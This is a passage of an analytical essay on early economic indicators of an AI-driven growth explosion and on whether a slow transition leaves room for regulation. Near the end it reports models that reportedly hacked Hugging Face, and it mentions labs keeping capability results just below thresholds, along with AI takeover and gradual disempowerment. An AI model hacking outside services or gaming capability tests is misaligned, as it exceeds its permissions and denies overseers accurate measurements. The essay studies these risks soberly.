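His argument depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital (machines, buildings and software). Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14% more capital per worker, and capital's share of their spending rises. If it is 0.8, they use about 9% more, and capital's share falls.

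If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one and computing keeps getting cheaper, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Growth then accelerates, because an economy can produce more machines much faster than it can produce more workers. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows.

Even an economy heading for a singularity could look ordinary for a long time. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, the workforce stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more effective every year. Growth takes about 70 years to explode. He therefore proposed six signs to look for beforehand:

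- The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Information capital, such as computers and software, is a growing share of all capital.
- The national accounts are missing a growing amount of productivity growth.

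Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He found that productivity growth was slowing and that the evidence on substitution was unclear. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share in the United States was around 40% and rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100.

That date is the weakest part of the exercise because it comes from extending a past trend in a straight line, and better AI could change the trend. But anyone can repeat the tests as new data arrive.

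### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson directs, now regularly tracks such indicators. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) covers 12 for the United States, including those on Nordhaus's list for productivity, capital's share of income and information capital.

It leaves out the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to produce, and missing productivity growth because nobody measures it regularly (the lab hopes to add this later using GDP-B). It also leaves out capital per unit of output, because its economists aren't sure whether that ratio should rise or fall. Firms might build a lot of capital before it becomes productive, which would raise the ratio, but each machine would eventually produce more and more, which would lower it.

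The lab adds output growth, interest rates, energy use and a less familiar measure called the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the fraction of a product's price that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker spends $30 on wages, keeps $20 as a return on its machines and pays $50 for parts. If the parts supplier spends $20 on wages and keeps $30, capital owners receive $50 in total, so the share is 50%. At 100%, machines would make the robot without any human labour, as in Trammell's example of robots that build more robots.

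For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far the indicator normally strays from the trend and for how long. It then simulates many paths after 2019 in which the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator only fluctuated around its 2010 level. It compares the real indicator, averaged over a year, with the simulated range. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and anything higher counts as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against a transformation.

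| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of firms' fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics and in the highest-scoring industry |

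The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation in these readings. Some signals would appear by chance. An indicator that had only fluctuated since 2010 would still have a 15% chance of a mild reading and a 5% chance of a strong one, so 12 of them would produce an average of 1.8 mild readings and 0.6 strong ones. If the indicators were independent, six or more signals would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But they overlap a lot. Three of the six signals concern how much of firms' capital is software or computing equipment, so one investment boom could set off all three.

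The choice of 2010 matters even more. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If the 95th percentile is three points above that level, the rise counts as strong evidence under this method, even though the trend hasn't changed. The lab deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. That makes some sense, since Nordhaus's theory predicts a long rise in capital's share. But the lab describes both of its strong readings as continuations of historical upward trends, so they provide little information about the effect of recent AI.

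Small movements can also change the count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings for May. July's extra mild reading came from interest rates, which an earlier edition, *Tracking the economic singularity*, had rated neutral. The lab's comment on interest rates was the same in both editions.

Output and productivity growth can't give much warning, because they are close to what GDP already measures. Spending on equipment and software could rise earlier, since firms have to buy computers before they benefit from them, but firms also buy computers during bubbles. Information equipment's share has only recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s, just after the dot-com boom, and no growth explosion followed that boom.

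### Interest rates

Bond prices could move much earlier, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a blog post in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

real interest rate = impatience + (preference term × expected growth)

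The preference term measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, and some would rather borrow now. With less money available to lend, the interest rate rises. If impatience is 1% and the preference term is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%.

Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the formula, this risk counts as extra impatience, so a 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

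Suppose investors are certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and then 30% for the next twenty. Growth would average about 20.7% over the thirty years, so a thirty-year bond would have to pay about 21.7% a year from the start, ten years before growth changed. A ten-year bond would still pay 3%, so Stanford's tracker, which uses the ten-year rate, would not show the expected acceleration.

Uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. If investors give that future a 10% chance and otherwise expect 2% growth throughout, the thirty-year rate is only about 3.35%. In the fast-growth future they end up hundreds of times richer and a bond repayment hardly matters to them, so they value the bond almost entirely for the futures in which growth stays ordinary.

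Chow and colleagues get similar results from a model in which transformative AI brings either 30% growth or, with a 15% chance, extinction. In the model, a 10% chance of such AI by 2043 raises the thirty-year rate by 0.5 points, a 20% chance by 1.1 points and a 45% chance by about three. A 50% chance by 2027 would have raised it by 13 points. The American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, below the model's prediction of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. They concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

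Investors may not see powerful AI coming, but Chow and colleagues argue that markets are often good at using scattered information. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, while producers of other candidate metals saw no such rise. The government had kept secret that the bomb used lithium. Chow and colleagues also estimate that if long-term rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon could make that bet, or borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

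The lithium investors were soon proved right, however, while a bet on interest rates pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, also by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argues that no analyst earns anything by finding out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Chow and colleagues answer that prices would fail to correct in time only if AI took over very suddenly and markets were slow to notice the danger. That is a fair reply to someone who expects a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeover.

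Interest rates also move for many other reasons. The thirty-year real rate rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In their model, a rise of that size would correspond to a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They find that countries with higher expected growth have higher real rates, but changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in rates, even over five years. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), Federal Reserve policymakers are still debating how AI will affect interest rates.

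Interest rates might not even rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues accept that greater uncertainty can lower rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. A worker who thinks AI will make the country rich but might take their job has good reason to save. New goods could also weaken the upward pressure on rates. If people always have something new to want, as in Trammell's models, the prospect of being richer later gives them less of a reason to borrow now.

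The direct evidence agrees with Maresca's model. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this would mean the releases made investors expect less growth, which seems an odd reaction to better AI. Perhaps the releases disappointed them, but the theory may also be incomplete.

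A large rise in long-term real rates without an obvious cause would still deserve attention, but it wouldn't show whether investors expected prosperity or disaster. In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance that transformative AI is catastrophic from 0% to 100% raises the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### Jobs for young workers

Payroll records could show AI replacing people before total output changes. A Stanford lab follows 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Its sample included 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lab groups occupations by how much of their work AI could affect.

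Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has since fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, these rates add up to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. The gap is much smaller for workers of all ages, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Young workers' jobs are declining mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and the lab finds no such pattern where people mostly work with it.

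Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 is a useful signal because the data are monthly and the group is small. They made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so a large change in their jobs could hardly show up in GDP. But the cause of the fall in junior hiring is disputed. The lab notes that researchers in Denmark found the same age pattern, but it didn't depend on whether a firm encouraged the use of AI. Another study found that remote work could explain the fall. And if firms hire fewer people because AI does the work, output might not rise for a while.

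### Revenue and share prices

Kokotajlo has agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than gross world product. Their revenue is easier to interpret because it shows what customers already pay for.

Revenue could move a couple of years before GDP. Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services a year in a world economy of $100 trillion, and their sales triple annually. Their accounts would show the tripling in the first year. But even if every dollar counts as new output, they would add only about 0.2 points to world growth that year and 0.6 in the second. Their contribution would not exceed the average revision to American GDP growth until the third year, when it would reach about 1.7 points.

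Reports on AI companies often use annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. For a company growing 10% a month, this is about 1.6 times what it sold over the past year. That makes annualised revenue a poor figure to compare with a year of GDP, though it is a reasonable measure of current sales.

Revenue can also be misleading when prices are cut, because it can fall while people use far more of the product, as spending on brass does in Wentworth's example. It would also exclude any system that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

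Share prices could move before revenue does, because they depend on the profits investors expect. Chow and colleagues think share prices are much harder to interpret than interest rates. AI companies' shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so fear of that outcome can offset the effect of higher expected profits on their price. A government might also seize the profits, and some of the most important developers may not be listed on a stock exchange.

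Faster growth can even reduce share prices. If a company's dividends grow with the economy, its value is roughly

next year's dividend ÷ (interest rate − growth rate)

Suppose impatience is 1% and the preference term is 2. With growth of 2%, the interest rate is 5% and the shares are worth 33 times next year's dividend. With growth of 10%, the interest rate is 21% and the shares are worth nine times the dividend. If the preference term is 1, the two effects cancel out and the shares are worth 100 times the dividend at either growth rate. Economists disagree about the true value of the preference term.

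Comparing the share prices of AI companies with those of other companies avoids part of this problem, because higher interest rates affect both. Investors also have a clearer incentive to get relative prices right, since they can profit within months by buying one share and selling another. So the value of AI companies relative to the rest of the market is probably more informative than the whole market's level. But it still reflects expected profits, which could rise because one company had beaten its rivals rather than because AI was about to transform the economy.

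### Measuring what AI can do

Researchers can test the models directly instead of waiting for customers or investors. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

METR can measure a model's time horizon around the time the model is released, before firms have adopted it, so neither adoption lag nor the weighting effect affects the measurement. The time horizon is therefore the earliest of these indicators that doesn't depend on a forecast. It also measures something closer to what the point of no return depends on.

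But a long horizon doesn't mean AI can replace an employee. A firm may need 99% reliability, and a model could fall far short of that on tasks it completes half the time. METR's tasks are also mostly technical work with clear goals, which requires little of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Horizons could therefore grow quickly while AI remained only moderately useful in most of the economy.

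The measure is also least precise for the most capable models. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do most of the tasks in a test, the estimate depends on the few longest ones. If there were only five of these, one extra success would move the score on them from 40% to 60%. METR can add longer tasks, but it has to find out how long people take to do them, which is slow and expensive when a task takes someone a month.

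### How they compare with GDP

The lead times in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has seen these indicators during an AI takeoff.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it might move | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Final output | When AI has spread widely | Revisions, construction booms and the weighting effect |
| Capital and software shares | Who earns income and what firms own | From a few years before GDP to the same time | Old trends and investment bubbles |
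| Long-term real interest rates | What investors expect | Up to decades before, if investors foresee AI | Many other causes, and AI might lower them |
| Young workers' jobs | Hiring in exposed occupations | Perhaps a year or more before | Remote work and other changes in hiring |
| AI company revenue | What customers pay for AI | About two years before | Price cuts, and systems that nobody sells |
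| AI companies' share prices | Expected profits | Several years before, if investors foresee AI | Changes in interest rates, competition and fear of catastrophe |
| METR's time horizons | Which tasks AI can do | Before firms adopt the model | Unrepresentative tasks and the 16-hour ceiling |

Time horizons and revenue are more useful together than separately. If both rose quickly, that would support Christiano's expectation that useful AI reaches the market early, even with GDP growth still near 2%. If horizons kept rising while revenue stalled, firms might be slow to adopt AI, or laboratories might be keeping their best systems to themselves. Those explanations call for different responses, and outsiders would need the laboratories' own figures on automated research to tell them apart.

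## Whether a slow transition leaves room for steering

An early indicator is useful only if people can act on it. Writers who find a slow AI transition reassuring usually expect it to leave time for steering, which means deliberately changing the transition's course or outcome through law, institutions or the choice of what to build. They argue that slow change gives people warning, the warning gives them time to respond, and the response changes the outcome.

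Each step can fail even if the others succeed. The Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of England's population, and in 1351, about three years after it arrived, Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers to hold down wages and imprison people who changed jobs. England's rulers had noticed the change and responded quickly, but enforcement failed and wages rose anyway, according to an essay from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank.

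### What people could do with the time

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to build resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Lawmakers often can't keep up with a new technology, but they can strengthen a society before they know exactly what will go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
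- building knowledge for later decisions, through research, expertise in government and transparency rules
- preparing defences that would help under any forecast, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, for example through competition and openly released models

They hope that people with very different forecasts can agree on everything they propose except spreading AI widely, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still spread AI, but cautiously, and would change course if it developed differently than they expect. That plan relies heavily on timely warning, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

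A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that their case for restraint doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people can also choose the direction of technology. They think new machines raise wages only if the machines make an extra worker more valuable to the employer and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Suppose a workshop's 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a week, and a machine lets 50 people make the same number. Output per worker doubles, but an owner who can't sell more shirts has no reason to keep the other 50. A machine that let people make something new could increase the demand for workers. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) suggests AI could do this in education and health,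 because personalized teaching and treatment might require more human work.

A review of the book in the TLS (2024) objects that a technology sometimes shifts power without any collective decision. Spears and bows gave weaker people a better chance against stronger ones than clubs had, and nobody regulated them to get that result. Choosing a direction is also harder when the same AI model can both help a nurse and replace one.

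Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, gives a historical reason for optimism. Printing, industry, nuclear weapons and the internet all caused upheaval, but new norms and institutions eventually made each governable. Makrehchi suggests watching whether audits and incident reports reduce harm from AI faster than the harm grows, and whether schools, law and labour markets can adapt within years. AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology, so Makrehchi thinks AI governance must work at "software speed".

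How reassuring this is depends on how long the adjustment takes and who has to live through it. Makrehchi's list of absorbed shocks includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. European states absorbed it, but many American peoples lost their independence and most of their population. The list also can't include any disruption that left nobody to govern afterwards.

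### British factory laws

Britain's factory laws show how long all three steps can take. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. By 1784, doctors investigating a fever near Manchester had already criticised children's long hours and night work in the mills. Parliament took another 49 years to pass a law with paid inspectors to enforce it.

| Year | Law | Enforcement |
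|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills may work at most 12 hours a day | Unpaid local visitors, with little effect |
| 1819 | Cotton mills may not employ children under nine, and those under 16 may work at most 12 hours a day | No inspectors |
| 1833 | Most textile mills may not employ children under nine, and those under 13 may work at most 48 hours a week | Four paid inspectors |
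| 1847 | Women and teenagers in textile mills may work at most ten hours a day | Owners use shifts to evade it until a new law in 1850 |
| 1867 | Parliament extends the rules to many other industries | Inspectors, with local authorities for small workshops |

Even the 1833 law was hard to enforce. England had no civil register of births until 1837, so doctors often had to judge a child's age by appearance. But the inspectors regularly reported their findings to Parliament, which gave reformers evidence for later laws.

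Much of the harm from the delay fell on children, including many whom parish authorities had sent from workhouses to live and work at the mills. Sources disagree about whether workers as a whole also lost out. The IMF article cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who finds that real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) rejects the idea that workers waited half a century for the gains, and warns that this idea could turn legislators against AI. But average wages don't show whom the delay harmed, because they could have risen while children worked 14-hour days and machines ruined the handloom weavers, whose trade Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* uses as a warning about AI.

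Several pressures forced the change. Workers formed committees to campaign for shorter hours, and in 1830 the land agent Richard Oastler published a letter comparing child labour in Yorkshire's mills to slavery. In 1832, a parliamentary committee heard workers describe beatings and injuries. Factory owners complained that the committee was one-sided, but the royal commission that followed also recommended limits on child labour. Many landowning members of Parliament had little money in mills and could vote for limits at no cost to themselves. According to the TLS review, factories also made it easier for people to organise by bringing them together in workplaces and city streets.

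None of this depended on growth statistics, which Britain didn't yet have. Parliament acted on testimony about what was happening inside particular mills.

The Industrial Revolution supports the view that people can steer a slow transition, but it also shows how much harm can happen first. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* puts its harmful phase at nearly a hundred years. Reformers could try again after the laws of 1802 and 1819 failed, but nobody would get a second attempt if a failed law let AI development reach the point of no return.

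### Competition between countries and firms

A government might have warning and time but feel unable to use them because of competition. Historians who think people control technology like to say that technology only opens a door. Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replies in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must eventually adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group.

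Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to modernise the country as fast as it could. Historians dispute how far Japan had given up guns, but the foreign threat clearly ended its isolation. Japan had been free to choose its own course for as long as stronger countries left it alone, and the sea helped keep them away.

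Competition did not prevent the factory laws, though. Mill owners warned that shorter hours would ruin them, and in 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that a mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the working day. Parliament limited hours anyway, and the cotton industry kept growing. A national law helped because it applied to every British mill, so a humane owner no longer lost business to a harsher one nearby. Foreign mills didn't have to obey it, but British mills were far ahead of them.

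AI companies compete more closely across borders, so a law in one country would protect them less. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it critical for the United States and its allies to keep control of AI's direction, and warns against slowing their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Countries could agree to slow down together, as they have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

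Dafoe still recommends trying to steer, but where competition won't cancel out the effort. Inventors could have developed the seatbelt before the car, for example, without making cars less useful. He also thinks choices matter more before a country commits to expensive infrastructure. But he warns that this requires spotting two workable paths and predicting where each would lead, which is very difficult.

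### Influence that lasts

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, questions whether steering would have any lasting effect. He asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done about industrialisation that would foreseeably improve the world today, and can't think of much. A transition can be enormously important without giving the people in it much influence over how it turns out. They can steer it only if some outcome is still undecided, would last, and can be recognised as good or bad in advance. Apart from the major religions, he finds few examples of choices that have lasted for many centuries.

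A slow transition doesn't answer this objection. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) agrees that new general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but having decades to act helps little if people don't know which actions will matter.

But most attempts at steering have more modest aims. The campaigners of the 1830s wanted a shorter working day in the mills, and they didn't need to predict the twenty-first century to succeed. Garfinkel's argument is much stronger against plans to shape the distant future than against laws that prevent harm over the next twenty years. The effects of choices about AI could also last longer than those of past choices, since a loss of human control might be permanent. Garfinkel doubted in 2018 that people would make irreversible decisions about AI soon, but he still considered work on AI safety and governance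 more promising than most alternatives.

### Losing influence while output rises

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control slowly, without a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Votes and boycotts also influence these institutions, but Kulveit and colleagues think dependence on people's work does more to keep the institutions responsive. If AI did nearly all the work, that dependence would disappear.

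Output could keep rising throughout the transition. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose output grows 5% a year, and labour's share of income falls by one percentage point a year from 60% to 20%. Over 40 years, output rises sevenfold and total wages more than double, growing every year until the last, when they are flat. Voters who looked only at GDP and total wages would see no cause for alarm, although workers' share of income had fallen by two thirds.

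People might notice the problem and still be unable to fix it. A firm that kept people in charge could lose customers to one that didn't, and successful AI companies could spend their profits influencing the politicians who might regulate them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes the feedback that makes things worse but omits the feedback that would counteract it. People who lose jobs or influence can form movements, strike and elect governments that reverse course. The economic historian Karl Polanyi saw this pattern in nineteenth-century history, where the expansion of markets led people to demand protection from them, such as the factory laws.

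Resistance is likely, as Jedlička says, but it may not succeed. Much of the factory workers' power came from the mills' need for their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. But the early laws protected children, who had almost no bargaining power, and Parliament passed them when hardly any factory worker could vote. Sympathy also helped, as did rivalry between wealthy groups. So people might keep some influence after employers stop needing them, though it would depend more on the goodwill of those who still have power.

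People would probably have the best chance of resisting while employers and governments still needed them. So a slow transition would mainly help people who act before the economic damage is obvious.

### What quiet GDP figures do to politics

Ordinary growth could persuade governments to wait before regulating AI. The R Street Institute's essay finds that AI hasn't yet transformed daily life or the role of the state, and recommends humility, experiments and patience in lawmaking. It warns that early rules often target the wrong problem, and credits light regulation of the internet in the 1990s with helping American companies. It also supported a moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected.

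When GDP growth looks normal, waiting to regulate AI is easier to defend, because companies can point to the cost of a new rule while the harm its supporters warn about hasn't happened. But a government that waits for GDP to change before acting is betting that Kokotajlo is wrong, even if it thinks it is being cautious.

However, an incident or a warning from a trusted expert could alarm the public while GDP growth stayed ordinary. Jedlička stresses that people act on how they interpret a situation, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could even cause major conflict before the technology itself did.

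Governments usually need economic evidence to introduce new taxes and income support, but they can restrict dangerous AI research after a single accident. Unremarkable GDP figures will therefore probably delay the economic policies more than the research restrictions.

### Laws that wait for an indicator

Trammell proposes laws that take effect when an indicator crosses a set threshold, so that legislators decide on a response before anyone needs it. If AI speeds up the economy but not the legislature, problems could develop faster than new laws can pass. Legislators might also find it easier to agree on a conditional law. For example, some people want a universal basic income because they expect AI to reduce wages, while others think it would be wasteful until wages fall. Both groups might accept one that begins to phase in if capital's share of income passes 80%. The same approach could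 work for safety rules that some people consider premature today.

The choice of indicator can greatly affect whether income support begins in time. In the earlier example with 5% growth, capital's share reaches 80% in year 40, just before total wages start to fall, so support would begin at about the right time. If output grew only 3% a year, total wages would start falling in year 27 and would be about 11% below their peak by the time the law took effect.

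Capital's share can also fail to show the problem at all, as in a country that imports its AI. Suppose firms earn $100 and AI replaces two thirds of their wage bill. For simplicity, assume the AI company has no workers or costs.

| | Before AI | AI company at home | AI company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| Payment to the AI company | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Firms' own profit | $40 | $40 | $40 |
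| Income earned in the country | $100 | $100 | $60 |
| Capital's share of that income | 40% | 80% | 67% |

Workers lose the same amount wherever the AI company is based. But when it is abroad, its income doesn't count in the country's figures, so the share never reaches 80% and the law never takes effect. A trigger based on total wages would work in both cases.

Capital's share would be a poor trigger for safety rules, even at home. A laboratory could build a dangerous system without selling it, and wages and profits would hardly change. GDP growth has the same flaw, and it can also fall while some kinds of production are still speeding up, as in Trammell's two-good economy. Tests of what AI systems can do would measure the danger much more directly, though laboratories might try to keep their results just below the threshold.

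Even a well-chosen trigger needs continued political support. A legislature can repeal the law before the indicator reaches the threshold, and the companies that would pay for the policy have more reason to lobby against it as the threshold gets closer. Phasing in the policy would help, because a small error in the data would then change the policy only slightly.

### How fast people responded in 2026

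Governments have regulated AI much faster than Parliament regulated factories. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its timetable let the Commission fine makers of general-purpose AI models from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal but less than four after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Although the process was slow, legislators were able to adapt the law during negotiations, adding specific rules for such models that the original proposal lacked.

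California moved faster. Its governor vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Since January 2026, the new law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

AI has also developed much faster than the cotton industry did. Cotton output grew by about 7% a year during early industrialisation. At that rate, it would have doubled about six times in the 62 years between Arkwright's mill and the law of 1833. If AI revenue triples every year, as in Christiano's calculation, it also doubles about six times in the three years and eight months between ChatGPT and the EU's power to fine. The comparison is rough and equates a power to fine with working inspectors. Still, it suggests that governments may be regulating AI no faster, relative to the industry's growth, than Parliament regulated cotton.

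The gap looks wider for AI research. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026, which is less time than most legislatures would need to draft and pass a major law.

Companies can respond faster because they don't need a vote. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. But a company that stops voluntarily can restart when it likes, and it has good reason to if its rivals keep going. Voluntary pauses can allow time to fix a particular fault, but they don't give the public a say in what happens next.

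A longer slowdown would need an agreement between governments. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Even under this plan, growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would have less than a decade to find most adults another source of income.
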